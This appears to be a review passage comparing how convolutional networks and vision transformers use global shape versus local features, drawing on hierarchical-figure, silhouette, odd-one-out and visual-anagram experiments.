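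Jacob and colleagues suggest that the choice of categories explains why learning to name photographs favours small details. About 90 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are kinds of dog, and since dogs have much the same overall shape, a network has to tell them apart by finer features. They propose testing this by training VGG-16 on very distinct categories, but they did not run that experiment.

### Which designs come close to people?

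Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, extended these tests to 32 networks. They examined 15 properties of human or monkey vision, including the global advantage, which they tested with the images and index from the earlier work. Each test gave a score between −1 and 1, where a positive score means the network has the property. They compared the scores with values from human behaviour or recordings in monkeys' brains. Most scores came from the penultimate layer, just before the class labels.

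They organised the networks into three comparisons:

- Fourteen networks of different designs, all trained to name ImageNet objects. They included older and newer convolutional networks and three kinds of vision transformer.
- Nine networks trained on objects, scenes or faces.
- Eight versions of ResNet-50 and a plain vision transformer with different training methods. Some learned without labels, and others learned from images with small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels.

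In the first comparison, only the plain vision transformers came close to a human-like global advantage, unlike the convolutional networks and the other two kinds of transformer, Swin and DeiT. Rajesh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to architecture, since plain vision transformers can connect distant patches from the first layer. They note that Swin applies attention within limited windows and combines the results in stages, which brings back some of the gradual processing of convolutional networks, and that DeiT learns partly by imitating a convolutional network.

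The explanation fits Swin well but DeiT less well, because DeiT has essentially the same layers as a plain vision transformer and differs mainly in how it is trained. If DeiT lacks the global advantage, then being able to connect distant patches from the first layer is not enough to produce it, and training must matter too. Replacing convolution with attention isn't enough either, at least by a different measure, shape bias. Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version in which attention over small neighbourhoods replaced every convolution. On images with conflicting shape and texture, the ordinary network had a shape bias of 23.2 percent, and the attention version had one of 20.2 percent.

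The published comparison also cannot show whether the plain transformers' global advantage comes from their design or from training, because none of the 32 networks is an untrained transformer. An untrained network can have a global advantage, as VGG-16 does before ImageNet training removes it. If a transformer with random weights had the same index as the trained one, the advantage would come from the design, and the question would be why training does not remove it as it does in VGG-16. If the untrained transformer had a lower index, the transformer would have acquired its advantage by learning from photographs.

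Two of the convolutional networks help test the conjecture about dogs, because they had learned to name scenes from Places365, a collection with no dog breeds to tell apart. Rajesh and colleagues again found a human-like global advantage in the vision transformers and not in the convolutional networks, so removing the dogs was not enough to restore it. The conjecture could still be right, because some kinds of scene also differ only in details, and nobody in these studies trained a network on a few objects with very different outlines. Hermann and colleagues suggest another cause. Networks are usually trained on random crops of ImageNet pictures, some covering only 8 percent of the picture, so the outline of the object is often incomplete.

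A global advantage does not make a network human-like in general. Rajesh and colleagues combined the 15 properties into a single measure, the Brain Property Match. For each property they took the gap between the network's score and the biological value, and they counted the negative part of any negative score twice. For example, if the human value is 0.1, a network with a score of 0.3 has a gap of 0.2, whereas a network with a score of −0.1 has a gap of 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3. The measure is then

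Brain Property Match = 1 / (1 + sum of the gaps)

A perfect match would give a combined score of 1. The best network scored 0.139, which corresponds to gaps that add up to about 6.2. ViT-B, a plain vision transformer, came ninth with 0.131, although it had only 6 of the properties and ResNet-50, which came twelfth, had 8. One of these properties is responding to relative rather than absolute differences in line length, as people do. Most of the convolutional networks had it, but none of the transformers trained on ImageNet did. Rajesh and colleagues advise against training networks to raise the combined score. They write that the double penalty is arbitrary and that a property with a small effect in people may matter more for everyday vision than one with a large effect.

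### Circles made of corners

Distances show how a network represents figures it never had to name. Another approach is to teach a network two labels with simple images, then test it on figures whose overall shape and small parts call for different labels. In *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) retrained AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, all previously trained on ImageNet, to tell plain circles from plain squares. They then tested the networks on large squares whose sides were made of small curved elements, and on large circles made of small corners. The networks consistently labelled the large squares as circles and the large circles as squares.

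The small elements in these figures are half-circles and corners rather than whole circles and squares. The networks were therefore responding to curves and corners, the local features that distinguish a plain circle from a plain square, and not simply finding a complete shape they had learned to classify.

In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) report that the networks relied on the small elements whether retraining changed the weights in only the last layer or in every layer.

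The training images did not require the networks to use the large shape. A plain circle is round as a whole and curved at every point, so a network can learn to label it correctly from either property. The result shows which property the networks learned to use when both were available, but not that they were unable to learn the large shape.

*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023), a review, reports that Baker and colleagues also trained networks on circles and squares made of more varied elements, such as crosses, tildes and thicker lines, which made the local features less useful. These networks labelled the earlier test figures by their large shape, classifying circles made of corners as circles and squares made of half-circles as squares.

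But two more tests cast doubt on whether the networks had learned the shape as a whole. When the large shapes consisted of short line segments pointing in random directions, the networks' answers were largely random. When the experimenters broke the circles and squares into fragments, the networks treated them just like complete ones. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks were still using a local feature, but one that covered a somewhat longer stretch of the outline. The overall direction of the outline stays constant along the side of a square and changes gradually along a circle. Randomly oriented segments remove this cue, while breaking up the figure preserves much of it.

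This explanation accounts for both results. It also shows that "local" and "global" are matters of degree, because a gradual change of direction is a relation between neighbouring elements. The networks had learned something about how elements are arranged, but only over distances too short for the complete outline to affect their responses.

Baker and colleagues conclude more broadly from this and related work that convolutional networks have no sensitivity to the global shape of objects. They attribute this to convolution itself, which adds up weighted values from a small neighbourhood. A square can be made of green dots or anything else and can appear in any position, so its shape depends on how its elements are related, whatever those elements are. They accept that fully connected layers could in theory learn relations between distant parts of an image, but doubt that such networks learn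 them in a form that carries over to new elements.

### Blurring the image first

Rezvani, Shekarizeh and Sabokrou (2023), in *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also used circles and squares, but with complete small shapes. They made 4,152 hierarchical figures that varied in size, line width and element spacing. They retrained ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, two convolutional networks with standard pre-training, on 3,000 images of simple circles and squares, then tested both on the hierarchical figures. Neither network had been trained on such figures.

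Rezvani and colleagues compared these networks with a small network of their own, the Global Advantage Stream, trained on the same 3,000 images. Its first step is a low-pass filter, which blurs the image by removing fine detail. The filter's blur varies by image and is set to the amount that maximises the entropy of the result (how varied and unpredictable the values are). Two convolutional layers then process the blurred image. The researchers took the idea from the pupil of the eye. When the pupil widens, more light falls outside the centre of the retina, where vision is less sharp.

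The accuracies at the two levels were as follows, where guessing would give about 50 percent:

| Network | Correct for the small shapes | Correct for the large shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.24% | 53.65% |
| Inception-v3 | 75.6% | 62.15% |
| Global Advantage Stream | 56.42% | 86.28% |

Rezvani and colleagues interpret the low scores in the last column as evidence that ordinary convolutional networks are weak at detecting global form. However, a network trained on plain shapes gives only one answer per image, "circle" or "square", so when the two levels conflict, an answer that is right for one level is wrong for the other. ResNet-18's score of 53.65 percent therefore shows that the large shape rarely decided the label, but the network may still have had information about that shape.

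The accuracies also understate how strongly the small shapes influenced the answers, because an answer can be right for both levels when the large and small shapes match. If every combination of circle and square were equally common, the two levels would conflict in half of the figures. The published percentages would then imply that ResNet-18's answers matched the small shapes in about 82 percent of the conflicting figures, compared with about 63 percent for Inception-v3 and 20 percent for the Global Advantage Stream.

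The training probably biased the networks toward the small shapes. Each small circle in a hierarchical figure has a continuous outline, like the circles the networks had learned to label, while the large circle is only a ring of separate items. A network that had learned to detect circles would find dozens of good examples at the local level and an unusual one at the global level. The fragments that Baker and colleagues used avoid this problem.

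The stream responds more to the large shape because the filter removes much of the detail that identifies the small shapes before any learned layer receives the image. The result confirms that blurring can make a network follow the global level, but it does little to explain how a network could keep both levels and give priority to the global one, as people do. Rezvani and colleagues also don't report accuracy separately for different sizes and spacings, although human studies show that size and spacing determine which level people take in first.

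They then joined the stream to the ordinary networks so the combined networks could use both blurred and sharp information. On photographs from 101 object categories, accuracy rose from 86.41 to 91.24 percent for ResNet-18 and from 90.50 to 92.40 percent for Inception-v3. The combined networks also did better on images with small changes designed to cause errors. In one such test, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 17.56 percent and the combined network's to 41.30 percent. These gains are useful, but the combined version of ResNet-18 has 34.1 million adjustable values, three times as many as ResNet-18 alone. Without a comparison network that has an equally large second stream and no blurring, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from global information.

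### Networks trained to name one level

The experiment by Hermann and colleagues is the clearest evidence that convolutional networks can use the large shape. Only one level of each hierarchical letter counted as correct, and the two levels never showed the same letter in any of the 3,250 images, so the networks had to use the correct level to classify the letters. In the studies with circles and squares, the networks could classify the training images using either level.

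Hermann and colleagues also tested whether the networks could handle figures containing letters they had not seen in that role during training. For the networks that had to report the large letter, they set aside every figure made of three particular small letters, such as T, U and E. This left 2,875 images for training and 375 for the test. A network might then have to recognise a large H made of small Ts without having been trained on any figure made of Ts. For the networks that had to report the small letters, they set aside three large letters in the same way. They repeated this with five different divisions of the images.

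With 26 possible answers, guessing would be right about 4 percent of the time. Even on figures set aside for testing, AlexNet and ResNet-50 named the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The comparison is fairer than most because the large and small letters come from the same alphabet and a perfect score is possible on either.

A third network, BagNet-17, classifies images using patches of 17 by 17 pixels and ignores how the patches are arranged. It learned the small letters better than the large ones, while AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters better. Naming the large letter therefore depends at least partly on information that extends beyond such small patches.

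These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that convolutional networks are insensitive to global shape. The networks learned to name a large letter regardless of which small letters formed it, which is close to the abstraction that Baker and colleagues consider difficult for them. But the experiment does not show how much of the large letter the networks needed. A short row of small letters makes a stroke, and a few strokes or junctions may be enough to identify a letter. The networks trained on varied circles and squares also succeeded with unfamiliar elements, but tests with random segments and fragments then showed that they used a more limited strategy. Hermann and colleagues did not run comparable tests on the letters.

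Hermann and colleagues also did not test for interference between levels, the other half of Navon's result. That test would compare a network's accuracy for small letters when the large letter matches them with its accuracy when the large letter conflicts. Their images don't allow this comparison because the set excludes all matching figures.

### Why the studies disagree

*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* argues that studies of shape often seem to conflict because some test whether a network can use a cue and others test whether it prefers that cue. This difference explains most of the disagreement about hierarchical figures. The table groups the results by readout.

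| Readout | Networks | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances | VGG-16 | None | Global advantage |
| Distances | VGG-16 | ImageNet | Local advantage in later layers |
| Distances | Other convolutional networks, Swin, DeiT | ImageNet | No human-like global advantage |
| Distances | Plain vision transformers | ImageNet | Global advantage close to the human value |
| Labels, levels in conflict | AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-50, ResNet-18, Inception-v3 | Pre-training, then plain circles and squares | Small elements usually decide |
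| Labels, levels in conflict | Global Advantage Stream | Plain circles and squares | Large shape usually decides |
| Accuracy at the trained level | AlexNet, ResNet-50 | Hierarchical letters | Large letter at least as accurate |
| Accuracy at the trained level | BagNet-17 | Hierarchical letters | Small letters more accurate |

ResNet-50 has been tested with all three measures. It shows no global advantage when measured by distances, follows the small elements after retraining on plain shapes, and names large letters well when trained to do so. Its architecture is the same each time, so the different results must come from what it learned and how the experimenters tested it.

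Both the labels and the distances suggest that convolutional networks with ordinary training respond more to the small letters than to the large one. This agreement strengthens the case for a local preference because the two methods have different weaknesses. Distances can be large without affecting the label, and labels can depend on which of two adequate cues a network happened to learn during retraining.

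For vision transformers, the evidence from hierarchical figures comes only from distances. Retraining a plain vision transformer on circles and squares, then testing it on circles made of corners, would show whether its global advantage also affects its labels.

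## Do networks notice when the parts of an object are rearranged?

A network trained on photographs has labels for objects such as camels and violins, though not for hierarchical letters, so an experimenter can rearrange an object's parts and check whether the label changes. Most such experiments use solid black silhouettes because they have no internal texture, which leaves the network only the outline.

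Rearranging the parts of a silhouette makes people much less accurate but usually has little effect on the labels networks give. It is harder to show that the networks contain no information about the arrangement, because other readouts reveal more about shape than the labels do.

### Scrambled parts and serrated edges

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, first tested VGG-19 and AlexNet on 40 intact silhouettes, half animals and half manufactured objects. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five most probable, out of a thousand. VGG-19 got 20 right and AlexNet 15, far above chance, but some of the mistakes were strange. For a bear drawn mostly with straight lines, VGG-19's top five included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". For an electric guitar, they included "shovel"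 and "hatchet". Baker and colleagues suspected that the network was responding to short stretches of outline, such as straight edges, wherever they appeared in the figure.

They tested this idea on silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin, chosen because VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for all six. They scrambled each silhouette by moving its parts around, which destroyed the overall shape but preserved most of the local curves. They also made a serrated version of each, with the parts in their proper places but a sawtooth edge all the way round.

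Ten students saw the scrambled silhouettes among 24 intact silhouettes of other objects and wrote down what each one showed. Another ten did the same with the serrated silhouettes.

| Silhouettes | People, shown for one second | People, no time limit | VGG-19, correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 97% | 95% | 6 of 6 |
| Scrambled | 28% | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| Serrated | 92% | 97% | 0 of 6 |

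The human score of 28 percent is the average over the six scrambled objects, though one passage of the paper gives 23 percent. The human scores for intact silhouettes come from the other 24 objects. People can usually name jumbled objects, but both figures are low, probably because a silhouette has no inner detail to help them.

VGG-19 missed only one scrambled object, the shirt, and its top five labels for that image included "sweatshirt". It often labeled the serrated silhouettes as curly-haired dogs, such as poodles, and the correct label ranked 96th on average. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks have access to local features of an outline but not to its overall shape.

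The results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. VGG-19 could give five answers, while each person gave one. People could also comment on the figures. All of them remarked that the scrambled figures were not real examples of the objects, and one described the violin as pieces of a broken guitar. VGG-19 has no label for a scrambled violin, so "violin" may be the best answer available to it. The network did not need the normal arrangement to choose that label, but it may still have represented the two arrangements differently.

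On average, VGG-19 gave the correct label 2.26 times as much probability when the silhouette was intact as when it was scrambled. The change in arrangement may explain part of this difference, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling also damaged some local features. The object anagrams in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* avoid the problem of the missing label, because each arrangement of the pieces forms a recognisable object.

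The failures with serrated edges are ambiguous too. A network that used both the overall shape and the edge's fine detail could still answer "poodle" if the sawtooth pattern resembled curly fur closely enough.

### Does it matter that VGG-19 already recognised the objects?

The experimenters had to choose silhouettes that the network recognised, because scrambling cannot lower a score that is already zero. But this probably made the six objects unrepresentative. Of the original 40 silhouettes, VGG-19 had recognised 13 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 7 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that manufactured objects often have a distinctive local part, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body.

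If they are right, choosing silhouettes that the network recognises favours objects with distinctive local parts, and scrambling should affect these objects least. Five of the six objects were manufactured, and the sixth was a camel. The experiment therefore shows that local features can be enough for VGG-19 to label an object, but not how often they are.

For some of the selected silhouettes, the correct label may have only just made the top five, so almost any alteration could have pushed it out. This makes it more impressive that five silhouettes still had the correct label in the top five after scrambling. It could also explain some of the failures with serrated edges, but probably not many, since the probability of the correct label was on average about 59 times higher for the intact silhouettes than for the serrated ones.

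Even so, six handmade pictures and one network are a small basis for a claim about convolutional networks in general.

### Silhouettes with one half flipped

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used silhouettes of animals, the objects for which proportions and arrangement should matter most. They altered each silhouette in two ways:

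- For a fragmented silhouette, they cut the animal in two across the middle and moved the halves apart.
- For a "Frankenstein" silhouette, they made the same cut, flipped one half from left to right and joined the halves again. A horse might end up with its head above its hind legs.

The comparison separates the effect of changing local features from the effect of changing configuration. Fragmenting a silhouette adds straight edges along the cut, which the animal does not have, but each half still faces the right way and lies on the correct side of the other. Flipping one half and rejoining it, which makes a "Frankenstein" silhouette, preserves nearly all of the local outline and adds no long cut edges, but puts the parts in the wrong relation to each other. A system that relies only on local features should therefore do worse with fragmented silhouettes and about equally well with intact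 and Frankenstein ones. A system that also relies on configuration should do worse with Frankenstein silhouettes too.

As *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* reports, people did worse with both kinds of altered silhouette. The networks did worse with the fragmented silhouettes but just as well with the Frankenstein silhouettes as with the intact ones. The pattern was the same in three kinds of network that might have been expected to do better:

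- a ResNet trained on stylised photographs, whose textures no longer indicate the category, to make it rely more on shape
- CORnet, a recurrent network, which processes an image in repeated steps and is modelled on the visual system
- vision transformers, which can combine information from distant patches in every layer

Baker and Elder also turned the silhouettes upside down, which made both people and networks less accurate. People lost less accuracy with Frankenstein silhouettes than with intact ones, but the networks showed no such difference. People seem to do better with upright animals partly because they recognise the normal arrangement of parts, which the Frankenstein silhouettes lack.

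These results are more convincing than those for the six scrambled silhouettes. The networks' accuracy fell when the silhouettes were fragmented or inverted, so it had room to fall for the Frankenstein silhouettes too. The join in a Frankenstein silhouette can also leave a kink in the outline, which should make the task harder for a network that relies on local features, yet accuracy did not fall.

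A weakness of the method is that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette, such as an owl seen from the front, barely changes it. The more symmetrical animals the test includes, the smaller the average effect. This cannot explain why people and networks differed, because both were tested on the same kinds of silhouette and people's accuracy did fall. But it would be more informative to report results separately for silhouettes that the flip changes a lot and those it barely changes.

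The flipped silhouettes also differ from intact ones in more than one respect, since they no longer look like any real animal. In a later study of brain activity, Samet, Kahlon and colleagues showed people intact and Frankenstein silhouettes along with artificial shapes of matched curvature. Such shapes could help separate responses to local curvature from responses to an animal's form.

### Does ignoring texture mean using the arrangement?

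Researchers often train networks on stylised photographs to raise their shape bias. If a high shape bias meant that a network used the arrangement of an object's parts, the ResNet trained this way should have had trouble with the Frankenstein silhouettes. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, using 2,400 photographs from ImageNet.

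They used a texture synthesis program to make two disrupted versions of each photograph. The program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until the image matches the photograph in certain statistics from a VGG network. To compute these statistics, the program multiplies the activations of each pair of filters in a layer at every position and adds up the products. The total indicates how often two local features occur together but not where, so an owl might become a jumble of feathers with an eye in the wrong place.

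Each trial consisted of the photograph and its two disrupted versions, and the network had to pick the odd one out. Wen and colleagues took the embedding F of each image from the network's final layer and computed its average distance from the other two:

D(i) = average over the other two images j of [1 − cosine similarity of F(i) and F(j)]

They took the image with the largest D as the network's choice and counted it as correct if it was the original photograph. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

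People did a similar task. The three images appeared for 800 milliseconds, and participants had two seconds in all to choose the one that differed. After every ten trials, participants saw one with the photograph, its mirror image and one disrupted version, where the disrupted image was the right answer. This discouraged them from simply looking for the intact object. Across 16,800 trials, the 32 participants chose correctly 85.5 percent of the time.

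| Network | Shape bias | Correct odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50, stylised photographs only | Highest of those compared | 52.6% |
| ViT-S (small vision transformer) | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B (medium) | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L (large) | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B, trained with DINO | Not measured | 74.9% |
| ViT-B, trained as a masked autoencoder | Not measured | 93.7% |

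The ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs had the highest shape bias but did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 at finding the odd one out. A network can evidently ignore texture without becoming more sensitive to overall structure. A possible explanation comes from maps of the pixels that most affected another ResNet-50, which was trained partly on stylised pictures. For an owl, these pixels were concentrated around one eye. Wen and colleagues suggest that the eye still looks like an eye when the style of the picture changes, so the network can rely on it instead of texture.

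The results for the three plain vision transformers are hard to interpret. The medium-sized network did much worse than both the smaller and the larger one, so the scores are weak evidence about the design in general. The results also fit poorly with those for hierarchical figures, where plain vision transformers came closest to people. However, the measures differ, since the odd-one-out test compares an intact object with two disordered images.

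The training method made a large difference to ViT-B's performance. DINO and masked autoencoding both work without category labels. DINO trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, and masked autoencoding trains it to fill in hidden patches. The masked autoencoder did better than people on the test.

To look for an explanation, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each patch's location from its embedding in a given layer. Locations became much harder to predict in the later layers of the ViT-B trained on labels, but remained easy to predict in the masked autoencoder. Filling in missing patches requires information about their positions, which a network trained only to name the object can lose.

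### What the odd-one-out test measures

The formula for D shows exactly when a network chooses correctly. Call the photograph P and the disrupted versions A and B. For P to have a larger average distance than A, the distance from P to B must be greater than the distance from A to B, because both averages include the distance from P to A. Comparing P with B in the same way gives a second condition:

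distance(P, B) > distance(A, B) and distance(P, A) > distance(A, B)

The network is therefore correct when A and B are closer to each other than either is to P. But A and B are also different arrangements of the same local features. A network equally sensitive to every change of arrangement would place all three images equally far apart and do no better than chance. Networks do well on this test if they group disordered images together and separate them from intact objects. This ability is useful, but it is not the same as sensitivity to arrangement in general.

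The disrupted images may also share traces of the program that made them, and a network could use those traces to group the images. Wen and colleagues used only pretrained networks for this comparison, with no untrained control. This omission matters because *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* describes a similar three-image test in which even a ResNet with random weights appeared to prefer shape.

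The ordinary ResNet-50's score of 69.4 percent is less clearly a failure than the comparison with people suggests. The program matched the photograph's local statistics, as measured by another convolutional network. A network that used only those statistics should find the three images almost equally similar and score about 33 percent. ResNet-50 scored about twice that, so it must have detected either some of the overall structure or differences that the program failed to remove.

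Wen and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 to tell intact images from disrupted ones. They doubled ImageNet's 1,000 categories to 2,000, so that disrupted owls, for example, belonged to a different category from ordinary owls. Making a disrupted image took about 55 seconds, so for training they ran only 10 of the usual 100 steps and made 100 images for each new category. They compared this training with the addition of stylised photographs:

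| Training of ResNet-50 | Correct label, ordinary photographs | Correct label, stylised photographs | Correct odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 26.1% | 69.4% |
| Stylised photographs added | 78.1% | 52.2% | 73.3% |
| Disrupted categories added | 77.7% | 24.9% | 98.6% |
| Both added | 77.8% | 52.2% | 98.7% |

Each kind of training greatly improved performance on its own test and had little effect on the other. Wen and colleagues conclude that using an object's overall structure and resisting changes in texture are separate abilities, and that a network can acquire both. This supports their broader argument that shape and texture aren't simply alternatives.

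In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-50 from scratch on only ten categories. Adding disrupted categories raised its accuracy on stylised photographs from 54.4 to 71.6 percent and also improved its odd-one-out score. The two abilities may therefore be less independent than the larger experiment suggests. Because the same kind of program produced the images for training and testing, it is also unclear whether the network learned to recognise intact objects, traces of the program, or both.

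### Where does one part end and another begin?

All these experiments depend on where the experimenter cuts the object. People see some cuts as natural, such as one where a handle joins a cup, and others as arbitrary, such as one halfway along the handle. Jacob and colleagues tested whether networks respond to this difference.

The human evidence again comes from visual search. People take longer to find a broken object among intact copies if the break is at a natural boundary than if it is elsewhere, so a natural break makes the object look less different from the original. Let d_n be the distance between the intact object and the object with a natural break, and d_u the distance when the break is unnatural:

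part processing index = (d_u − d_n) / (d_u + d_n)

The index is positive for people. In VGG-16, it became positive in the intermediate layers and then negative in later ones. It did not decline this way in an untrained VGG-16, so training caused the decline. Natural boundaries often lie at sharp inward corners of an outline. If the trained network responds strongly to these corners, a break that destroys them would change its activations more than a break along a smooth edge, which may explain the decline.

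In a second experiment, which used no breaks, Jacob and colleagues took objects that they could divide into either natural or unnatural parts. They tried to use the differences between parts to predict how different two whole objects were. Natural parts gave better predictions for people, but they gave little or no advantage in most layers of VGG-16. An advantage appeared in some of the later layers but did not last. The untrained network gave similar results.

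None of the other four convolutional networks they tested showed a human-like effect of object parts either. This makes the experiments with rearranged objects harder to interpret, because the network may not represent the pieces an experimenter moves as units, even though people see them as parts. It might be sensitive to the arrangement of smaller features, which stays the same when a whole leg or handle is moved.

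### Can networks be sensitive to shape but not to arrangement?

Two years before the experiments with scrambled silhouettes, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They found that networks trained to recognise objects in photographs became sensitive to shape features that matter to people, without any training on the test images.

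Some of their evidence came from a standard set of drawings of everyday objects. According to Baker and colleagues, networks correctly labelled 80 to 90 percent of the drawings in colour, about 70 percent without colour, and about 40 percent as silhouettes. Baker and colleagues got a similar result with their own silhouettes, so the two teams disagree more about what the data mean than about the data themselves. Forty percent is too high for a network that makes no use of shape, but far below what people can do.

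Kubilius and colleagues also found that the networks were sensitive to non-accidental properties, which are features of an outline that usually stay the same when the viewpoint changes, such as whether two edges are parallel or converge. For artificial shapes, the networks' activations matched people's judgments of similarity more closely than they matched physical similarity.

None of these results requires a network to be sensitive to how the parts of a whole object are arranged. A network can detect that two nearby edges are parallel without detecting how a neck joins a body. The networks of Kubilius and colleagues could therefore respond to shape much as people do in this limited sense and still treat Frankenstein animals like intact ones.

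Short viewing times might also have contributed to the agreement between networks and people. *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* points out that Kubilius and colleagues showed their images to people for only 100 milliseconds, which leaves little time for the feedback in the brain that helps group parts into a whole. Feedforward networks have no such feedback and may resemble only the first, rapid stage of human vision. But the review also describes a study in which networks agreed with similarity judgements that people made without a time limit, so brief viewing cannot be the full explanation.

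The review proposes two ways to reconcile the evidence. Networks may be sensitive only to local shape, or they may represent more of the shape in intermediate layers and discard it before assigning a label.

Some of the studies it describes support the first proposal. In one, experimenters either changed how the parts of an artificial shape were related or moved a part without changing the relation. Networks were no more sensitive to a changed relation than to a moved part unless the experimenters had trained them to classify changes in the relation. In another study, a classifier trained on network activations could often mark out the full area of an object but gave its parts different category labels, as if they did not belong to one thing.

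Other studies support the second proposal. One compared how a network represented photographs, detailed line drawings and simplified sketches. The convolutional layers represented the drawings much like the photographs, which had the same contours. In the fully connected layers that followed, the drawings became more like the sketches, which had the same plain white background. Shape information apparently lost influence shortly before the network assigned a label.

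*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* tested both proposals by comparing how networks represented photographs and silhouettes whose local or global shape had been damaged. Plain feedforward convolutional networks showed no ability to integrate shape across the whole object. Networks with recurrent connections, or with residual connections (which add a layer's input to the output of that layer or a later one), were weakly sensitive to global shape in their intermediate layers but lost this sensitivity in later layers. Each proposal may therefore be right for different networks.

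This explanation also fits Baker and Elder's results. They tested a ResNet, which has residual connections, and the recurrent CORnet, but measured how accurately the networks labelled the silhouettes. If these networks discard global shape before the last layer, their labels would not reveal a weak sensitivity to it in the middle layers. The masked autoencoder's high score on the odd-one-out test also fits, since it had not learned to assign labels and so its training was less likely to make it discard information about where things were.

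*Shape-selective processing in deep networks* notes that a network might use both local and global shape in photographs, even if only its local features still work on a plain black figure. None of the experiments with silhouettes rule this out. The odd-one-out test uses real photographs, but the disrupted versions are unlike anything in ordinary training. To show that a network ignores global shape in photographs, experimenters would need to rearrange the parts of objects in images that otherwise resemble its training images.

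## Can networks tell apart two objects made of the same pieces?

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, by Fenil Doshi, Thomas Fel, Talia Konkle and George Alvarez, uses pairs of images called object anagrams. Both images in a pair are made of the same sixteen square pieces, arranged to form a different animal in each, such as a wolf and an elephant. Unlike a scrambled violin, each arrangement has a correct label, and a network that ignores the arrangement can get at most one of the two right.

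Some networks name both animals in more than three-quarters of these pairs. An ordinary ResNet-50 does so in one pair out of six, and networks that use only very small regions of the image almost never do.

### How one set of pieces makes two animals

The images come from a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures from written prompts. The model is trained to estimate the random noise added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise, estimates what noise to remove so that the picture fits the prompt, removes a little of it, and repeats this many times.

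Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, showed how to make a single picture fit two prompts. For a wolf and an elephant, Doshi and colleagues' version works as follows:

1. Start with random noise, divided into a grid of four by four squares, and pick a random new order for the squares.
2. Estimate the noise in the picture as it stands, using the prompt for a wolf.
3. Move the squares into the new order and estimate the noise again, using the prompt for an elephant.
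4. Move the squares of the second estimate back to their original places, so that the two estimates line up pixel by pixel, and average them.
5. Remove a little of the averaged noise from the picture, then return to step 2.

Let z be the noisy picture, P the move into the new order, P⁻¹ the move back, and N(picture, prompt) the model's estimate of the noise. The combined estimate is then

½ × [N(z, wolf) + P⁻¹ N(P z, elephant)]

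A dark smear tends to survive this process if it can serve as, say, part of the wolf's back and part of the elephant's leg. A mark that suits only one of the animals tends to fade, because the two estimates pull it in different directions. (The printed formulas differ slightly from this. They add the estimates without halving them and use the first animal's prompt for both. These are probably slips, since the accompanying text assigns the second estimate to the second animal.)

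Geng and colleagues proved that the method works only when the change between the two views is an orthogonal transformation, a class that includes any reordering of pixels. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise in which every pixel varies independently of its neighbours. Shuffling the pixels preserves this independence, whereas blurring the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlated.

The model first makes a 64 by 64 pixel picture, and a second stage enlarges it to 256 by 256, so each finished piece is 64 pixels wide. All the prompts ask for simple black paint on a grey background, so the texture does not reveal which animal is shown. The two images in a pair have the same colours and the same edges within each piece.

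The networks do not receive exactly the same pieces, however. Doshi and colleagues crop each image to its central 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of most of the networks, which removes 16 pixels from every side. A piece in the corner of the wolf loses 44 percent of its area, while the same piece in the middle of the elephant loses nothing. Most of the lost strip is probably grey background, so the effect may be small, but testing the uncropped images would settle this.

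Averaging the estimates can also produce poor pictures. *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) describes how conflicts between the two views can merge the content in a rigid, unnatural way and make each animal harder to recognise. These problems are worst in models that work on a compressed version of the picture and take few steps. Doshi and colleagues used a model that works directly on pixels, so their pictures should be less affected, but a network could still fail on a pair because one of the animals is badly drawn.

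### Why both images have to be right

The set contains nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. Most of the networks score each of ImageNet's thousand categories, so Doshi and colleagues assigned a group of these categories to each animal. They took the assigned category with the highest score and counted its animal as the network's answer. The groups are broad, with "tiger" including lions and cheetahs, for example, and "wolf" including coyotes.

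The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

Configural Shape Score = pairs with both images correct / all pairs

Someone guessing at random would get one image in nine right, and both images right in one pair out of 81, or 1.2 percent.

Scoring the images one at a time would be much more lenient. A network that responds only to the pieces might answer "wolf" for both the wolf and the elephant. If it gave the same answer to both images in every pair, and that answer was right for one of them, it would classify half of the images correctly, far above the 11 percent expected from guessing. Its Configural Shape Score would be zero, because the two images in a pair never show the same animal.

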